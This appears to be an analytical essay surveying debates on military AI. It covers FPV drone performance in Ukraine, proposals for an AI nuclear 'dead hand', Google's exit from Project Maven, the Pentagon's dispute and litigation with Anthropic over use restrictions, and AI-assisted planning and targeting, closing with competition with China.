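The 43% success rate covers only missions the team flew. The team often refused requests because of weather, broken equipment or jamming, and including those requests lowers the rate to between 20% and 30%. This implies that the team turned down between a third and a half of what its commanders wanted. Most flights went after targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. Fewer than 10% of missions were precision strikes that only an FPV drone could have made. A sortie cost about $500 in materiel, and a mortar shell less than $100.

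Jajcay doesn't discuss AI, but his figures allow a rough estimate of what it could add. If the drones lost to enemy jamming had done as well as the rest, the hit rate would have been much higher, at about 62% (43 out of 69). But software wouldn't repair a dud warhead, and in his experience a quarter of the drones couldn't take off.

Skilled pilots are also scarce. These drones began as racing toys and are hard to fly. Ukraine's basic course takes about five weeks, but most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job, and even experienced ones hit trees and power lines. In *How Ukrainians learn to pilot kamikaze drones that destroy tanks*, Kliment also reported an urgent need for trained pilots more than two years into the war. Near the ground, where hills and buildings block the signal, Jajcay's pilots sometimes pointed the drone at the target and hoped that momentum would carry it there.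 A program that recognizes the target and steers the last stretch would help with both the lost signal and the shortage of skilled pilots.

That program makes the drone an autonomous weapon only if the software selects the target. If the pilot picks a truck and the software only holds the course, a person has made that choice. But when jamming starts before the pilot can pick a target, the drone has to find the truck itself, which meets the definition. Designers can move from the first kind of drone to the second in small steps, each an understandable response to better jammers.

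A drone that trails a fiber-optic cable can't be jammed, so it offers an alternative to autonomy. Both armies increasingly use these drones, according to the analyst Robert Tollast in RUSI's *In northern Ukraine, it was boy vs. Russian drone. The boy won*. The cable can snag or break, so units often send two or three drones on a mission as backup. When Jajcay wrote, ten kilometers of cable roughly doubled the price, and pilots reportedly found these drones even harder to fly, which makes the pilot shortage worse.

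Evans interviewed Jajcay for the members' podcast in War on the Rocks' *When FPV Drones Fall Short* (2025). In April 2026, Michael Kofman told Evans about a wide "kill zone" along the front where drones threaten whatever moves. The two accounts can both be true, because enough drones can make a road unusable even if each one is more likely to fail than succeed. At Jajcay's 43% success rate, three drones sent at the same truck have about an 81% chance of at least one hit, provided that one jammer doesn't stop all three.

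Jajcay and Kofman do disagree about what Western armies should buy. Jajcay recommends mortars and, for the rare precision strike, a more expensive Western loitering munition such as the Switchblade. Kofman told Evans that Western systems often fall short in Ukraine, so a higher price doesn't guarantee better performance. Neither account shows that autonomous drones work better. Jajcay's covers one team, he doesn't give the number of flights, and much of the equipment has changed since. A similar record from a team that flies AI-guided drones would be much better evidence than another year of strike videos. Even then, any improvement might not be due to the drones. A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's recent improvement partly to drones but much more to using them together with infantry and artillery.

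### The "dead hand"

Horowitz accepts the phrase "human in the loop" only for nuclear weapons. In August, contributors Lowther and McGiffin (2019) had proposed something close to the opposite in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article about nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds a nuclear strike.

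Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that deterrence works only if an enemy believes the United States will detect an attack, decide on a response and get the order out. Soviet bombers needed hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might cut it to six. Stealthy cruise missiles could also destroy the command system before anyone noticed them. At some point the president won't have enough time to decide, and an enemy may conclude that a first strike would work.

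They see three options and dislike something about each. The country could build forces that survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, and accept enormous casualties before it responds. It could strike first on warning that an attack was coming. Or it could place weapons near its rivals, so that they have equally little time to react and therefore agree to negotiate. Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, pick the matching response from those the president had chosen ahead of time, and direct it.

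The proposal goes further than its title suggests. In Lowther and McGiffin's account, Soviet leaders would have switched on Perimeter, the original "dead hand", only if they feared losing command of their forces. The American system would itself assess the incoming attack. Lowther and McGiffin don't insist on such a system, and say their main concern is the shrinking time to respond.

In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019) replied in War on the Rocks a month later that warning time isn't shrinking much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance, so it gives more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can't reach a command post in Nebraska, and submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien thinks the new Russian weapons are meant to get past American missile defenses. He doesn't address the hypersonic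 cruise missile, though, which is the source of the six-minute figure.

O'Brien's second argument holds even if the six-minute figure is right. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that mastered Go, but Go players can see every stone, whereas in a nuclear crisis the enemy feeds false information to sensors and destroys some of them. A system that ignores strange data may miss a real attack, and one that reacts to it may start a war. O'Brien would use AI to sort intelligence for people. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis.

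He also lists more conventional remedies: mobile command posts, aerial refueling for the president's aircraft, and letters of last resort, which are sealed orders for submarine crews. As in the AI proposal, a leader decides in advance what the letters say. But a person on the submarine must conclude that the country has been attacked before opening the envelope, and can wait for days to do so. That delay points to the weakest step in the original argument, the need for speed. Deterrence needs retaliation to be certain, but it needs retaliation to be quick only if the weapons or the people who command them won't survive. Weapons on submarines at sea are hard to destroy, so the case for speed rests on the vulnerability of communications and leadership. Tougher radios and a clear line of succession address that more directly than a machine that decides whether to retaliate.

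Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He agreed that AI was limited but didn't expect the limits to last five or ten years. He pointed out that people also make mistakes under stress, and that layers of safeguards have so far contained them. He was right about how fast AI would improve. O'Brien's doubts about computing power look dated, but his point about corrupted data doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

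Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, thought the debate overlooked a likelier development. They wrote that the nuclear command and control system already used older forms of AI, and that the question was where deep learning would be used next. They identified 99 of the system's components from public sources and judged about 39% of them plausible candidates for deep learning, mostly in areas like signal processing and communications. Their estimate of more than 93 candidates in all seems to apply that share to the highest count of components, 240. The lowest count, 107, would give about 42.

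Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener also worried about errors that add up. If 93 components each work correctly 99.9% of the time and fail independently, there is about a 9% chance that at least one is wrong at any given moment. Most such errors would be harmless, but a few might not be, especially if similar software processes both the satellite and the radar warnings, which are supposed to check each other.

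The outlet returned to the subject in May 2026, when Horowitz discussed his own article on AI and strategic stability on Horns of a Dilemma, the podcast of its journal. The notes to War on the Rocks' *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) point out that nuclear applications rely on simulated data, a problem that better computers can't remove. Nobody has recordings of a real missile exchange to train on, so a system can only be as good as its designers' guesses about how one would look. The episode also covers the habit of rejecting good advice because it came from an algorithm, and the opposite habit of trusting a machine too much, known as automation bias, which can make a person in the loop a poor safeguard against a false alarm.

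It also considers countries whose nuclear forces might not survive a first strike, for which machine-speed conflict is particularly dangerous. Lowther and McGiffin's reasoning fits such a country better than the United States. If it has few missiles and no submarines safely at sea, its leaders really might have to use their weapons within minutes or lose them, and they would be the most tempted to automate. A false alarm there could start the war that Americans were trying to deter.

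Under American policy, a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The clearest statement Horowitz cites is the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 also put guardrails on AI in nuclear decisions, according to a New York Times report quoted by Currier. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The public commitment is now weaker, though the omission doesn't authorize automating a launch, and a planned classified annex may cover the subject.

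The Senate committee's bill would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that it leaves out a proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. It is also narrower than the 2022 promise, which covers both the information that reaches the president and the order the president gives. Under the bill as Liang describes it, software could still give the president a false but high-confidence warning of incoming missiles.

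## The debate over AI in the Pentagon, technology companies and China

The companies that build the Pentagon's AI software help decide how it is used, because they can refuse the work or attach conditions to it. In 2018, for example, Google decided to leave Project Maven, a program the Pentagon had begun a year earlier to analyze drone video with AI.

### Google leaves Maven

Journalists revealed Google's part in Maven in March 2018. The Intercept (2018) reported that several thousand employees signed a letter demanding that the company stay out of "the business of war", more than 700 academics signed another, and nearly a dozen employees resigned. In *Google to drop Pentagon AI contract after employee objections*, Harwell (2018) reported that the head of Google's cloud business told staff in June that the company would let its 18-month contract expire the following March. Google did not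 promise to avoid other military AI work.

In their letter, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, the employees argued that Google could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to others, and that the contract would damage its brand and its ability to hire. The commercial argument probably gave the protest its force, since Google needed AI engineers more than it needed one Pentagon contract.

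The Modern War Institute at West Point published a reply arguing that Silicon Valley and the military share interests, and that leading technology companies end up in the world's conflicts anyway. Google was arguably at war already, since its YouTube service hosts combat footage. But hosting that footage is very different from helping an air force analyze drone video. A better argument for taking the work is that the Pentagon will otherwise buy from a less careful company. Maven continued after Google left, and Palantir built the Maven Smart System that grew out of it. The employees could still answer that they were responsible for their own work, whoever did it next.

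War on the Rocks contributors have disagreed about the Pentagon's side of this dependence. Jake Chapman called reliance on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military buyers, "a trap". Gene Keselman and Fiona Murray later called dual-use a strategy. If it is a trap, the danger is that a supplier with plenty of civilian customers can afford to stop selling to the Pentagon.

By 2026, Google had signed a new Pentagon AI contract, and its employees' leverage looked more limited than before, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

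### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted the Pentagon's business. Its chief executive pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic insisted on excluding two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

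In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Talks with Anthropic broke down in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract, label the company a supply chain risk or compel it to cooperate. He announced the label on February 27, hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and the Pentagon sent formal notice on March 4. Rosen (2026) calls the label unprecedented against an American company. Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, while the department was reportedly relying on Claude in the war.

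Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that one company can't be allowed to control the military's rules and policies. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026) likewise argued that the federal government, including Congress, should set the terms of war. This is a serious objection to letting suppliers write policy, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company.

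It is a weaker justification for the punishment, because the Pentagon can buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms, and it soon did. OpenAI announced its own deal and claimed to have secured the safety terms Anthropic wanted and more, according to Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. Duffy read Hegseth's broad declaration as an attempt to destroy Anthropic. On May 1 the Pentagon expanded the list of companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, which makes any single company's conditions matter less.

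Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical. *Anthropic and the DoW* quotes the company as saying that today's models were "simply not reliable enough" and that the Pentagon had declined its offer to help improve them. Testing could show whether a given model is now reliable enough for a given weapon. Directive 3000.09 bans no type of autonomous weapon, so under "any lawful use" the Pentagon would judge reliability by itself, and much would depend on how well it tests. The objection to surveillance is different, because a more reliable model would make surveillance more effective, which is what the company feared.

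At least two War on the Rocks contributors took up the dispute elsewhere. Brianna Rosen blamed failures of governance. Michael Horowitz appeared on a ChinaTalk episode about how Anthropic's limits would fit the Pentagon's culture and how China benefits from the blacklisting.

The courts have split over the government's two parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which the company challenged separately. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August Judge Rita Lin in California, ruling on one designation, found "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the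 unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk.

Software that refuses a task during an operation is a problem for a commander whatever the reason. But unlike sabotage, a restriction announced in advance gives the commander a chance to plan around it.

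On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In late October, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, according to Toh and Mullins (2026) in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*.

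### From data to daily use

Claude is hard to remove because the Pentagon slowly connected it to other systems. Buying a model is only one part of adoption. Suppose the Army wants a program to predict which helicopter gearboxes will fail. Someone has to collect maintenance records that units keep in different formats. Testers have to find out whether a program trained on helicopters in Alabama works in desert dust. Buyers need money from a budget that Congress wrote before the program existed. Mechanics have to learn when to overrule the program, and someone has to order parts based on its predictions for them to have any effect.

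War on the Rocks contributors have between them blamed each of these steps for delays. When the Pentagon was setting up its first central AI office, Richard Kuzma wanted infrastructure to come first, and Horowitz and Casey Mahoney called technology "only half the battle". Matthew Cook argued in 2020 that the "humble task of implementation" was the key to AI dominance. Erik Davis wanted Army commanders trained to understand data. Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Bryon Kroger wrote about software lock-in in purchasing, the difficulty of leaving a supplier once everything depends on its product. By 2025 Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin were writing about the Pentagon's "testing dilemma". These arguments can all be right, because fixing one step moves the delay to the next.

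The Pentagon created its central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), in 2018 to spread AI beyond Maven and to give the armed services common tools so that each didn't have to build its own. But JAIC depended on data and software that other offices controlled. In 2022 the department combined it with its data and digital-service offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The merger put related jobs under one chief, but the services kept their own budgets, and much of their data stayed where it was.

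In the same period, the chair of Congress's AI commission, Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, Robert Work, published the commission's 2019 call for ideas in War on the Rocks. Later articles on the site included Andrew Imbrie's on AI and bureaucratic politics and Eric Lofgren's guide to "not killing or mutilating" AI research. Both writers attributed much of the trouble to problems in government that a better algorithm wouldn't fix.

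### The planning experiment at Nellis

In 2025 an experiment at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada compared software with human planners at building courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, give the results:

| | Time taken | Plans rated viable |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | under 1 minute | 97% |
| Human planners | about 19 minutes | 48% |

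"Viable" here means roughly that a plan could work with the available fuel and forces, not that it was the best plan or pursued the right aim. One operator called the software's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

Josh Richards and Gabe Arrington caution that the effort was a two-week sprint, well short of a full deployment. They also note that the vendor whose tool scored 97% had standardized the data, cleaned up spreadsheets and translated written material for the software beforehand.

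The one-minute figure excludes that preparation. Suppose it took two hours. The planners could solve six problems in that time, and the software would overtake them at the seventh. Across 50 problems, the software would average less than three and a half minutes each, including preparation. But if the enemy destroys a runway or the fuel figures turn out to be wrong, someone has to prepare some of the data again. The software's advantage depends on how often that happens, and it may happen often in a war.

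Richards and Arrington want fewer headquarters staff producing information, but would keep most of those who coordinate it and are accountable for it. A smaller staff is easier to move and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to detect. But it also has fewer people to step in when a network fails or a section chief is lost, so Richards and Arrington propose testing the idea at one headquarters first.

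The trial should last long enough to show how the software affects junior officers. Planners gain experience by doing the routine work that the software would take over. A headquarters could run well for five years with people who learned by doing that work, and then have trouble replacing them.

### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that this was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. According to the book *Project Maven*, which they cite, the program has since sped up to 5,000 targets in a day.

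The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, so people and munitions now limit the bombing, rather than the software, which can handle 5,000 targets. If a careful review takes 20 minutes (an invented figure), 340 targets a day would require about 14 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would require more than 200.

Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry don't oppose fast adoption, and they think many of the rules the Pentagon has cleared away were overdue for removal. Its AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracts and hiring unless a law imposes them. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. They complain that the Pentagon has removed the old system without building enough of a new one. The June 2026 White House memorandum made assurance, meaning that AI is reliable, controllable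 and lawful, one of its four pillars, but it named no office to provide it and directed no money to it.

The 30-day rule widens this gap. If each of the eight cleared suppliers released a new model every three months, testers would face 32 models a year, or one every 11 days. The old practice of testing a system once and using it indefinitely doesn't suit software that changes so often. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, and had said nothing about their status when Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August.

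Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. It dates from 2025, so the figures describe older models, and it tests answering from memory rather than sorting the intelligence that Maven supplies. They also warn that operators will trust fluent recommendations too much, and that operators will learn to distrust poorly tested models and work around them. Both can happen, perhaps with distrust replacing trust after a bad strike, but they call for different training.

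Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, is less impressed by the results in Iran. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, he finds that AI made the strikes faster and more numerous but brought no strategic success and didn't change how America fights. War on the Rocks lists Evans's own article on the war under the title *Tactical Success, Strategic Failure?*

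Steckler uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks in military AI. Software alone is easier to spread than drones, which need factories and, for now, Chinese parts. He expects a major war to remove many bureaucratic obstacles, but possibly too late for the military to redesign doctrine, training and supply. Like Kane and Chaudhry, he wants the Pentagon to modernize testing and oversight instead of gutting them, because troops will use AI only as widely as they trust it.

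Jon Lindsay's 2023 article in the outlet's journal, the *Texas National Security Review*, helps explain both cases. He argued that military AI depends on institutions because automation works best where people have already agreed on goals and organized the data, and war disrupts both. At Nellis, the vendor organized the data before timing began. Maven had been in the works for nearly a decade by the time of the Iran war, and American forces chose when that war began. Neither case shows how the software would perform if a capable enemy attacked its networks and fed it false data from the first hour.

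### Three claims about China

People who talk about an "AI race" with China may mean that one country has better AI models, that one country puts AI models into military service sooner, or that rivalry makes both countries less careful. Any of these could be true without the others.

Sebastian Elbaum's *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026) is mainly about who has the better models. He cites Stanford's *AI Index*, in which the gap between the top American and Chinese models on one leaderboard shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Evans's H20 episode concerned an exception to those limits. Elbaum argues that chip controls can't preserve the American lead because of distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs.

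A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, records its answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to give similar ones, including the reasoning where the teacher shows it. The answers serve as worked examples that would have been expensive to produce any other way. The developer needs only access to the teacher's answers and doesn't have to steal any files, so a closed model can also be a teacher.

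Elbaum's main example supports his argument less than he suggests. He writes that Stanford researchers distilled Meta's Llama into a student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama. But the student was built from Llama itself, and the teacher was an OpenAI model. The $600 went toward improving the behavior of a model that Meta had already paid to train. Distillation can still save a rival a lot of money and time, but the rival needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. Export controls therefore still matter, even if they delay rivals less than before.

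Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaisons inside AI companies, get exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release, and adapt them quickly with fresh data from the field. If exclusive access lasted three months, a rival needed two more to copy the model, and the Pentagon took six months to put it into service, the rival would have a copy before American troops had the original. The plan also depends on companies welcoming Pentagon staff and delaying their own sales, yet the Pentagon has spent most of 2026 trying to exclude one of the three companies Elbaum names as the leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

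He grants that a better model is necessary but not sufficient for a military advantage. Kane and Chaudhry go further and argue that the outcome of competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a technology, not on who fields the most advanced system first. Jeffrey Ding, one of four specialists whom War on the Rocks asked in early 2025 whether China or the United States was winning in AI innovation, rejects the idea that AI is a race won by the first inventor. His research on past industrial revolutions found that countries gained most by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies. Horowitz and Radha Iyengar Plumb, a former head of CDAO, also questioned the usual view in *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race*, an article listed by the Council on Foreign Relations.

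On this view, a lead of a few months in AI models matters less than trained people, usable data and working networks. China has trouble here too, and Jessica Liao and Joshua Arostegui have written in War on the Rocks about procurement bottlenecks in its military. The strikes on Iran show that the United States has used AI on a large scale in at least one kind of operation, but it is still unclear who is ahead overall, since China has not fought a comparable war.

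Rivalry could make safety harder even if neither country is clearly ahead. Suppose each military can test a new targeting program for a year or for a month. Neither can see how long the other tests, so each may assume the other will take only a month and do the same, although both would be safer if they took a year. The Pentagon's 30-day rule fits this pattern, though officials might want faster adoption even if they had no rival.

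Some contributors disagree with the rush to adopt AI. In *The Case for Caution*, Morgan Plummer argued that the US military should not yet be organized around AI. Kane and Chaudhry think haste can also slow adoption, because troops bypass systems they don't trust. If so, a military that tests its software for longer may have it in wider use a few years later. The Pentagon could check this by recording which AI tools its units stop using, and why.
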